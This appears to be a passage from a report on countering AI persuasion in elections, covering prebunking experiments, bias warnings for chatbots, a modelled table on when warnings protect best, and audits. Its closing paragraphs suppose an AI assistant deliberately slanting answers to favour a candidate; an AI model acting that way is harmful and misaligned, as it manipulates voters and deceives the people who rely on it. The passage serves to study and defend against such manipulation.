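Voters can also be prepared by "prebunking", which means refuting a false claim before they meet it in full. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, recruiting 5,432 registered American voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024. Some read an AI-written article or talked with a chatbot that refuted rumours about either voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls. Others received AI-written material on neutral subjects such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims, for example that thousands of non-citizens had voted in Nevada.

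People who had seen the refutation believed the rumours less. The difference remained when the researchers re-interviewed 4,385 participants between 11 and 15 November, one to three weeks later. It also extended to rumours the refutation had not covered, which suggests voters don't need a separate warning for every false story.

Trust in the election rose at first, but the gain later shrank. The drop may reflect the election result rather than ordinary decay. The second interviews took place after Donald Trump had won, and voters who back the winner tend to trust an election more once they know the result. A large shift of that kind could hide what remained of the effect.

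The article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did. Only about a tenth of participants were assigned to articles, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but an article is cheaper and an election office can send it to everybody. Participants read the rumours minutes after the warning, which makes the experiment less informative about real campaigns, where days or weeks might pass.

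Warnings about the chatbot itself can also make it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had about 2,100 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. ChatGPT then shifted their views over a quarter less than it shifted other participants' views, and they argued back more.

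However, the chatbot in that experiment was correcting mistakes, so the warning made people less receptive to accurate information, just as it would to a slanted argument. A politician who persuades supporters that every chatbot is biased may make them harder to manipulate, but also harder to correct when they believe a false rumour or have the wrong date for the election.

### When to give a warning

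A warning can come so early that its effect fades before voters need it, or so late that some persuasion has already happened. The best time depends on how fast warnings fade, which nobody has measured well, but a simple calculation gives a rough answer.

Suppose a voter is equally likely to have a persuasive conversation on any of the last 14 days before voting, and its effect fades along the power curve that fits the British trials of AI conversations. A warning weakens only the conversations that come after it. The table shows how much protection a warning gives, where 100% is the protection from a warning that is completely fresh in every conversation. In one column the warning fades as slowly as the effect of an AI conversation, and in the other it fades as fast as the effect of a presidential television ad.

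| When the voter receives the warning | Protection if warnings fade slowly | Protection if warnings fade quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before voting | 43% | 14% |
| 14 days before | 61% | 35% |
| 7 days before | 41% | 28% |
| 3 days before | 23% | 19% |
| 1 day before | 10% | 10% |
| 14 days before, and again 7 days before | 72% | 49% |
| At the start of every conversation | 100% | 100% |

A single warning works best at the start of the risky period. Waiting until the last few days is a mistake in both columns. A reminder a week later helps, especially if warnings fade quickly.

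A false story that appears two days before the vote calls for a later warning. A voter warned 14 days before the election would have 50 per cent of the warning's protection left if warnings fade slowly and 20 per cent if they fade quickly. A reminder a week before the election would raise those figures to 62 and 33 per cent. A reminder in the last three or four days would protect even better against a late fake, but would come too late to help much with earlier conversations.

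These days are all counted back from the date each person votes, so an election office that mails ballots could include the warning in the same envelope and remind other voters when early voting opens and again in the final week.

The bottom row of the table is achievable for chatbots, because a company can show a notice whenever someone asks about a candidate. Anthropic already shows banners when users ask about voting procedures. The effect of a notice that the assistant can be wrong or one-sided would not have to last for days. However, people may stop reading a notice they see constantly, and a company that was deliberately slanting its answers would have no reason to show one.

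In that case the warning would have to come from outside, and an audit that reports within days could provide it. If auditors found in the last week before the election that an assistant was favouring one candidate, voters would hear about it while they were still asking the assistant questions. If the warning worked as well as the one DiGiuseppe and Robison measured, nearly three-quarters of the effect would remain among people who kept using the assistant.
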